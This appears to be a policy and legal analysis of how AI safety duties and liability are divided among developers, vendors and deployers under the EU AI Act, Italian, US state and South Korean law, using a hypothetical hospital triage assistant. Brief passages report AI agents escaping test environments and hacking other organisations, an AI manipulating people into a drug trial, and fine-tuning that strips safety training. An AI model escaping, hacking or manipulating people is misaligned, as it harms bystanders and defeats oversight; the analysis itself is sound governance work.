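The oversight rule resembles Porter and colleagues' capability condition, which a nurse with no authority to overrule the software wouldn't satisfy. The reporting rules turn Custers and colleagues' duty to signal a problem into law and specify who should receive the signal.

The Act requires the assistant to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the vendor must state in its instructions. It doesn't specify how many heart attacks the assistant may miss, and it leaves most of the detail to technical standards. A hospital can compare two vendors' stated figures only if the vendors tested on similar patients.

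### When the duties start

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
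| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

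The triage assistant could fall under either of the last two dates. Under the Omnibus, a product in both categories follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, but the clause on dates has no special rule for such products. On a plain reading, the vendor should prepare for December 2027.

Even then, older systems get a grace period. If the vendor first sells the assistant in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The grace period ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include a public hospital. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigns, even ones that would make the product safer. Courts may have to decide whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

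Medical device makers complain that they must satisfy both device law and the AI Act, and they had hoped for a bigger change. The Omnibus moved only machinery out of the group of products subject to both product law and the AI Act. But it lets the Commission waive particular AI Act requirements where product law already protects people equally well, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which ones. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework.

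### How a customer becomes a provider

A deployer can acquire a provider's duties without intending to. Suppose the Dublin hospital cancels its contract with the vendor, subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot and has its IT staff instruct the chatbot to sort patients. The hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the European Commission's *Article 25*, because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. It must then manage the risks, write the documentation and arrange the assessment.

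A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one takes on the provider's duties. If it only rebrands the system, it can agree by contract that the original provider keeps those duties.

The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it still has to help. The Omnibus made this duty more specific. The chatbot company must supply enough technical documentation for the hospital to check compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This addresses the information problem that the Ada Lovelace Institute identified.

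However, the duty to help does not apply if the chatbot company has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms may be enough. This exception is defensible when a company really wants to keep its product out of hospitals, but a company could also add the sentence to every contract and keep selling to customers it suspects will ignore it.

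When a vendor rents a model to build its own triage assistant, Article 25 requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, except developers of general-purpose models. The Omnibus added fines for breaching the duties to cooperate and to make these agreements. The Commission's AI Office can also publish voluntary standard terms, which should help a small vendor more than a general right to negotiate would, because the vendor can show them to its supplier instead of paying a lawyer to write a contract.

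Not every company fits neatly into these roles. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes four kinds of company: those that provide foundation models, those that fine-tune them, those that integrate them into products and those that deploy the products. According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. A company that fine-tunes a model in January, sells a product in March and uses it in its own clinics in June would have three sets of duties to track.

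### Duties for general-purpose models

A developer of a general-purpose model has duties even if nobody has yet used the model for a high-risk purpose. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Catastrophic Liability*, using the example of a hiring tool. The tool is high-risk because of how employers use it, but the model underneath may be dangerous because of its capabilities, whatever its intended use.

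The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every such developer to keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

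The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats 10²³ operations, a hundredth of that, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A developer whose model reaches the higher threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. One criterion, Kierans and colleagues note, is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

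Developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model from theft. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the legal text, which covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it.

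These rules do little for the woman with chest pain. Below the threshold, the developer must give the vendor information but doesn't have to reach any particular level of safety. Above it, the developer must reduce large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons, but an ordinary triage error isn't one of those risks. The vendor therefore has almost the whole statutory duty to make the assistant accurate, which is close to the arrangement that can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' game. The information duties weaken but don't remove the developer's incentive to leave the work to the vendor.

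According to the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a vendor would have to use more than 10²⁵ to modify it. A vendor that fine-tunes the model on medical records with 10²¹ operations uses one ten-thousandth of that threshold. A company that exceeds the threshold only has to document its own changes.

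The test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The Act would still cover a product built on such a model if its use were high-risk. For other uses, a company could remove a model's safeguards without taking on a model provider's duties.

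### Lighter duties for small firms

Most companies in the EU are small and can't write as much documentation as a large developer, so small and medium-sized firms (those with fewer than 250 employees) can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. Small and medium-sized firms can also simplify parts of their quality management system if they have no partner or linked companies.

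The Act reduces small firms' paperwork but keeps the same safety requirements for their products. The amended text requires providers of every size to respect the "degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed to comply.

Maximum fines are also lower for small and mid-cap firms. For most breaches, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while small and mid-cap firms face whichever is lower. A vendor with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000. That limit protects the vendor from ruin, but Shavell's work on companies with few assets suggests that it may prefer to risk the fine if proper testing costs more than €120,000. The regulator's power to take the product off the market may therefore matter more than the fine.

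### Who checks compliance in the EU

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

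The AI Office also supervises many products whose maker built the underlying model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. In the Dublin case, the AI Office would oversee the large developer's model, and Irish authorities would oversee the vendor and the hospital. If the assistant began to miss heart attacks after a model update, neither the AI Office nor the Irish authorities would supervise the whole supply chain, so they'd have to work together.

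The Commission has opened a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report the model's developer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A vendor that receives poor documentation from the developer can complain there, although it may hesitate if its only product depends on that developer.

National enforcement is less advanced. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission about their contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

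Statutes assign duties but don't show whether anyone performs them. Publishing a summary of training data is one of the few duties that outsiders can check. In late August 2026, the AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That was a year after the duty began, although some of the companies may have had only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027. The AI Office also asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, duties whose performance is much harder to check. Kierans and colleagues argue that developers' secrecy makes their safety claims difficult or impossible for outsiders to verify.

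Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta hasn't signed, so it must demonstrate another adequate way of meeting the same legal duties.

The first big dispute may be over when the duties begin. In October 2026 the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could follow that month or in January. But as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing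 in real-world conditions.

In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that under this exemption the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This seems sensible as policy, because a bystander suffers the same harm whether or not the model was for sale. It is less clear that the text means this, since an escaped model isn't a product that someone has chosen to sell. The companies could argue that the exemption covers them, and the Commission could argue that Article 55 expressly includes risks from development.

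### A crime without an injury in Italy

Italy has attached criminal penalties to some of these duties. Legislative Decree 160/2026 has been in force since 30 September 2026. It makes it an offence to omit required technical safeguards or human oversight measures from a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life, public safety or individual safety, even if nobody is hurt. The offence applies during design, training, production and sale, and also covers unlawful alteration of a system.

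According to an overview of the decree published by Mondaq, a company that designs or sells the system can commit the offence intentionally or through gross negligence, which carries a lower penalty. A professional deployer commits it only by intentionally failing to provide the required oversight. If the hospital were in Milan and its managers carelessly left the assistant unsupervised one night, they probably wouldn't have committed this crime. They would have if they had endangered patients by knowingly cancelling the oversight to save money.

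The fine for a company is 600 to 1,000 "quotas". An Italian court sets the value of each quota between about €258 and €1,549 based on the company's finances, so the fine ranges from about €155,000 to €1.5 million. A court can also ban the company from contracts with public authorities, which could hurt a vendor of hospital software more than the fine.

The offence will probably have little effect at first because it punishes the omission of legally required safeguards, and most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027 or later.

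The decree also connects safety duties to compensation. If a company breaches an AI Act duty and someone suffers harm, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise. Judges can order companies to hand over logs, risk assessments and other records once the claimant has made a plausible case. If a company refuses without good reason, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. These rules would ease one of the hardest parts of a negligence claim for the patient with heart damage, but she would still need to identify a breach. The decree creates no new strict liability, though it preserves claims under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

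### American states and South Korea

The United States has no general federal statute on AI safety, so some states have passed their own. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers" regardless of how their models are used. These are developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

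The civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. A start-up that trained an equally powerful model would have some duties but wouldn't face those fines. Revenue is a reasonable measure of how much paperwork a company can afford, but a poor measure of how dangerous its model is.

New York's RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that made it less strict and brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

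Neither law would help much in the hospital case. The vendor and the hospital have no duties under either law, and the developer's catastrophic-risk duties are aimed at much larger disasters. California defines such a disaster as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Colorado's 2024 AI law required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and healthcare. Legislators postponed the law and then, in May 2026, before those duties took effect, replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which drops the general duty of care. From January 2027, developers must give deployers documentation about how their systems work and what those systems do badly. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system, explain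 unfavourable decisions and offer a human review.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases duties on both how AI is used and how much computing power went into training it. Businesses that develop "high-impact" AI, or offer products based on it, must manage risks, explain results where possible and provide human oversight. Healthcare is one of the high-impact areas. Developers of models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet further criteria must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The Act distinguishes businesses that offer AI products from users who receive them, so a hospital that only bought the triage assistant might have few duties of its own. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

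| Law | Trigger | Who holds the duty | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use | Providers and deployers | Providers manage risks and document; deployers oversee, monitor and report | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Generality, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Model providers | Inform regulators and product builders; above the threshold, test and reduce systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
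| Italy, Decree 160/2026 | High-risk use and danger to life or safety | Developers, sellers and professional deployers | Adopt the required safeguards and oversight | About €1.5 million for companies |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | Publish safety information; report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Publish safety information; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
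| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Use in important decisions about people | Developers and deployers | Developers document; deployers notify, explain and offer review | $20,000 per violation |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Use, or 10²⁶ operations plus other criteria | AI businesses | Manage risks, explain results and provide oversight | 30 million won |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine in the EU is €600 million, tens of thousands of times the maximum in South Korea. The US state laws may change again because President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

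### Should duties follow roles?

Software companies generally favor dividing duties by role. In *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, a December 2025 article from the trade association BSA, its chief US lobbyist, Craig Albright, argues that each company should answer for what it can control. A developer can assess the risks of training a model, while a deployer knows how it uses the finished product. If a law blurs these roles, one company may be held responsible for things it didn't do, and consumers don't get the protection that legislators intended.

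Albright favours a duty of care under which anyone who takes certain listed actions is presumed to have complied, and gives Colorado's original law as an example. He opposes strict liability, arguing that it would make no sense to hold an egg supplier liable when a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill.

The argument for matching duties to control is strong, and Floridi's examples of cyclists and boats also support it. The egg example is less convincing because it assumes that the bakery made the mistake. If the eggs arrived contaminated with something that no cooking could destroy, most people would want to hold the supplier liable. A language model that consistently misreads jaw pain is closer to the contaminated eggs.

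Role-based duties also depend on each company having the information it needs to fulfill them. A hospital can't inspect a model that runs on the developer's servers, and even with access it would struggle to interpret the model's billions of parameters. It may not even discover its own errors, because a patient whom the assistant wrongly sends home may go to a different hospital. The EU's information duties help, but a developer can tell deployers only about the failures it knows of.

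A company that sells a general-purpose model can't test it for every job customers may give it. Article 25 of the EU AI Act deals with this by moving the duty to whoever chooses the high-risk use. This is fair to the developer, but it may leave the customer with a duty that only the developer has the technical ability to carry out. For example, a hospital can add warnings and checks to a chatbot but can't retrain it.

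Thresholds based on computing power don't solve this, and they miss some dangerous models. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model that can design new proteins, with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Specialised models like this could matter more for biological risks than a much larger chatbot. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the same abilities with far less computing power. The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly addresses the problem, but it covers only general-purpose models, and someone has to notice the danger first.

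Laws that combine several triggers leave fewer gaps but are more complex. California's rules don't cover a small model in a triage product, but the EU's do, because the EU also regulates the use. The vendor then has to work out whether it is a provider, whether its product is a medical device and whether its fine-tuning was extensive enough to affect its duties. It may have to pay for legal advice before it pays for testing.

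### Amodei's proposal

The most ambitious recent proposal is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines legislation that would bind his own company and others that develop the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company with a model much stronger than its predecessors would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

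Most of the laws above take effect when a company sells a model or someone uses it, so the developer still decides whether to train it. Giving officials the power to block training would let them act earlier, which makes sense if a model can escape or be stolen before release. But they would have to predict how dangerous a model will be before it exists. If they were wrong, they would either block useful work or approve something harmful.

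David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a team of evaluators costs a small company a much larger share of its revenue than it costs Anthropic. But thresholds like California's would exempt most small companies, and the waiting period would hurt the leaders most, since rivals could use those months to catch up. Sacks's charge would be stronger if the legislation let Anthropic and its largest competitors choose the evaluators or write the tests.

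## Liability without fault and insurance for AI harm

Amodei's plan would let officials block a dangerous training run, whereas strict liability lets the developer decide whether to go ahead and makes it pay if someone gets hurt. Strict liability doesn't require testing, but testing saves the developer money if it costs less than the claims it prevents.

An obligation to pay for injuries works as an indirect safety duty, which a company can meet in whatever way costs least. The company can also choose to pay for some injuries because preventing them would cost more. A duty to act removes that choice, so a triage vendor that skips a legally required test breaks the law even if no patient is harmed and the vendor has set money aside for claims.

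Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer can be liable if its product injures someone because it lacked a necessary safety update. But the directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates. Unless another law did, a vendor could stop maintaining an old AI triage assistant and budget for the injury claims.

Britain introduced strict product liability in 1987, following the scandal over thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives two original reasons for it. Manufacturers can absorb a loss through insurance or slightly higher prices more easily than an injured consumer can, and consumers struggle to get the evidence needed to prove fault. Both reasons apply to the woman with chest pain.

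### Software as a product

The EU directive replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that reach the market or enter use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, while the 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. Software now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and any company that is a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer.

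The vendor of the triage assistant would therefore face strict liability in Dublin, but probably not in London, where the existing law generally does not cover pure software. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* points out that Northern Ireland also has to adopt the directive, so a patient in Belfast may soon have a claim that a patient in Liverpool lacks.

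Information isn't a product, so the directive doesn't cover an e-book that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. A chatbot that gives the same wrong dose is harder to classify, because the chatbot is software but the dose is information. The injured person probably has the better argument, since the directive names AI systems as products and recognises that running software can cause damage.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model and the vendor builds its assistant on it, the patient can claim from the vendor but not from the university. Supplying software for money is commercial, and so is supplying it for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives a model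 away without collecting personal data.

### What the patient still has to prove

The patient in Dublin must prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use and any ability of the product to learn after sale. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, they also consider whether it failed to do so. A triage assistant exists partly to catch emergencies, so missing a heart attack should count as evidence of a defect. The vendor can't avoid liability by listing every possible error in the manual. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

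She might still lose. If the assistant misses 2% of heart attacks and experienced nurses miss 4%, a judge could decide that the public isn't entitled to expect a lower error rate. Under strict liability for defects, people harmed by a product that isn't defective bear the loss themselves.

The directive helps her most with evidence. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose what it has, and even to compile new documents and put them in a form she can understand. Judges can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the papers. The court must presume that the assistant was defective if:

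- the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the assistant breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction, like a glass bottle exploding in normal use.

If the injured person proves a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect or the causal link if she shows that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

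The second presumption on the list turns some breaches of the AI Act into evidence of a defect. For example, an assistant without the logging the Act requires would count as defective unless the vendor proved otherwise. But the Act's high-risk requirements start in December 2027 at the earliest, so for the first year patients will have to rely mostly on older rules, such as medical device law.

### Who pays under the directive

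The vendor is liable as the manufacturer of the finished assistant. The large developer is liable too if its model is a defective component that made the assistant defective. Liability is joint and several, so if the model consistently misreads jaw pain, the patient can claim her whole loss from either company. The developer has a defence if the vendor's design or instructions caused the defect. If the vendor's form cut off the patient's description, for example, she can claim only from the vendor.

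When the manufacturer is outside the EU, a claimant can seek compensation from its importer or its authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, she can turn to a fulfilment company, which stores and ships other companies' goods. A distributor becomes liable if it can't tell her within a month which European company to pursue, or who its own supplier was.

The hospital isn't on this list. A deployer that only uses the assistant isn't liable under the directive, though the patient may have a claim against it under national law. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's. A substantial modification generally changes the product's purpose or performance in a way that its maker didn't foresee and that makes it more dangerous. Continued learning can also substantially modify an AI system. A company that modifies another's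 product can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its changes didn't affect.

No contract can reduce what a company owes the patient, but a manufacturer that uses a small software firm's component can agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm after compensating a victim. This protects a small firm whose code ends up in a large company's product. In AI, however, a small vendor often builds on a large company's model. The directive leaves most other questions of recovery to national law, so it may not stop the large company from using its contract to make the vendor bear the cost of compensation.

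### Liability after the sale

A kettle maker can usually defend itself by proving that the defect arose after the kettle left its control. A software company often can't use this defence because, under the directive, it remains in control for as long as it can supply updates. It is liable for defects caused by an update, a missing safety update or the product's own learning. If a March update makes the triage assistant worse at recognising jaw pain, the company can't defend itself by showing that the assistant worked well in January. The company remains fully liable if a hacker exploits a weakness in a defective product, but it may owe less to a person who neglected to install an update.

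A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. AI developers often can't explain why their models fail, but that isn't enough for this defence if the defect was discoverable. Testing the triage assistant with enough descriptions of chest pain would probably have revealed its defect. The defence is more plausible for an ability that no existing test could reveal. Member states may abolish the defence for particular kinds of products when the public interest justifies doing so.

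### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used professionally. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't qualify on their own. A man whom a hiring tool rejects because of his race therefore can't claim, and neither can a company whose servers an AI agent breaks into. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that software sold purely to businesses is largely outside the new rules. Claims expire after ten years, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear.

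A second law could have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, partly through rules on disclosing evidence, but withdrew it in 2025. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on national governments' reluctance at a debate in October 2026. Síkela added that the AI Act and the new product rules already cover some aspects of liability. In an interview published a few days before the debate, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that fines under the Act may punish a company without compensating its victims.

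The debate divided the parties that usually support the Commission's president. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the Socialists wanted the withdrawn directive back, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said the EU already had a full rulebook. The Greens sided with the Socialists, and one of them, Kim van Sparrentak, called for a liability law that covers the testing and development of AI. Such a law would go further than the product directive, under which a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it hadn't yet sold its product or put it into service.

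The division isn't purely between left and right. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, includes the German conservative Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law.

### A British proposal to split the uncertainty

In October 2026 the Law Commission published provisional proposals to bring AI under strict product liability in Britain, regardless of how companies supply it. Its *Product liability* page lists a response deadline of 14 January 2027 and an expected final report in late 2027. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate. The consultation also asks whether an AI model should count as a product separately from the system built on it. If it did, patients might find it easier to claim directly from the large developer that made the model.

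According to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), the Commission wants to allocate risk to those who create, control or benefit from a product. These grounds resemble the philosophers' principles of contribution, ability and benefit, though control isn't the same as wealth. The proposals don't give a formula for weighing the three grounds against each other.

The most original idea applies when a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. The defendant could either accept the alleged defect, in which case damages would start at 50% of the loss, or dispute it and take on the burden of disproving it. Suppose a patient loses £600,000 and can prove that the alleged defect would have caused her injury. Accepting the defect costs the vendor £300,000. If disputing it costs £100,000 in legal fees that the vendor can't recover, the vendor should dispute only if it thinks its chance of winning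 is better than two in three. At exactly two in three, it expects to pay £100,000 in fees and £200,000 in damages, the same total as accepting.

A quick half payment may suit a patient who can't afford years of litigation. But some victims of bad products would get only half of what they lost, and some makers of good products would pay for harm they didn't cause.

### The ARCH Act

The boldest recent proposal is the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 as a draft for US state legislators to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), whose author also wrote the bill, proposes applying the strict liability rule for ultrahazardous activities to the most powerful AI systems. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that it was defective.

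The text in Tsalidis, in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, applies to harm that reaches any of four thresholds:

- 100 deaths
- 500 people with substantial injuries or illness
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold if they come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. If a developer's models caused 99 separate hospital deaths in a year, the families would have no claim under the Act, but a hundredth death in the same period would make the developer liable for all 100. The families would have to find one another and prove that the models caused each death. The count also does not subtract lives saved, so a model that prevented 5,000 deaths and caused 100 could meet the threshold.

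These thresholds exclude the lone patient with heart damage. A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), might help her. It would treat the most advanced models as products and allow joint and several liability along the AI supply chain.

The ARCH Act makes only "frontier AI developers" liable, which the draft defines as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. Each such developer in the "chain of development" is jointly and severally liable, including the maker of the original model, any that substantially fine-tuned it and any that released its weights. Suppose company A trained a model, company B added dangerous abilities to it, and the result caused $3 billion of harm. The victims could collect the full amount from A. If a court found that A contributed 70% to causing the harm and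 B 30%, A could then recover $900 million from B. The court would consider how much each company's work caused the harm, how much it shaped the model as used, and how close the company's actions were to the event.

The Act would exempt deployers, vendors and users unless a frontier developer controls them. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can barely test or fix the model. The Act would therefore void any contract that makes another business reimburse a frontier developer for this liability. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of release, including one caused by a model that somebody else derived from those weights. The developer can't recall copies of the weights, so the rule mainly gives it a reason to test before release,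 or not to release.

| | EU directive | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Any death or injury, and damage to non-professional property and data | Catastrophes above the thresholds |
| Must the victim prove a defect? | Yes, with help from presumptions | No |
| Large developer | Liable if its model is a defective component | Liable |
| Small vendor | Liable as manufacturer | Exempt |
| Hospital | Liable only if it builds or substantially modifies the tool | Exempt |
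| Can the developer pass the cost to the vendor? | Mostly a question for national law | No |
| Free open-weight model | Exempt outside commercial activity | Developer liable for five years |

The two laws treat the vendor and the developer in nearly opposite ways. The directive puts the vendor first, which makes sense for a single missed heart attack, because the vendor chose the use and should have tested for it. But a vendor with five employees can't pay for a disaster that costs billions, so it makes sense that the ARCH Act places liability on the developer in that case.

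The exemption weakens the vendor's reasons to be careful. A vendor can strip a model of its safeguards using far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and it would then owe nothing under the Act even if its change made the disaster possible. Victims could still sue it for negligence, since the Act preserves all other claims.

Legislators have considered other ways to divide liability. The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would make the deployer a backup defendant. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. An Illinois bill would instead limit developers' liability for disasters of roughly the size that the ARCH Act covers. It would protect a developer that published safety reports and didn't act intentionally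 or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI supported that bill in April. By October its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports.

### Is advanced AI like dynamite?

American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI in the same way. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If a driver in a large SUV hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or the driver needed such a large car. Similarly,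 a court would ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released a model that nobody knew how to make safe.

The best argument for strict liability is that it can give a company reason to hold back a release when the known precautions aren't good enough. A company that takes all of them can still impose a serious risk, and fault-based liability gives it little reason to wait. Under strict liability, it would compare the expected harm with the expected profit, and might delay the release.

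Compensation can't deter a company from risking harm that would bankrupt it many times over. Weil proposes that after a near miss, the company also pay punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a similar system could have caused far worse harm.

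The size of the catastrophe that punitive damages can reflect depends on how often near misses occur. If a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion, and there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could reflect a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so Weil's version would probably need a change in the law.

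Keith Porcaro reached a similar view of strict liability after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) suggests that the company hosting a model and the customer using it might both be liable for the whole harm, whereas the ARCH Act would exempt the customer. He admits that courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical dangers, and stolen data may not qualify.

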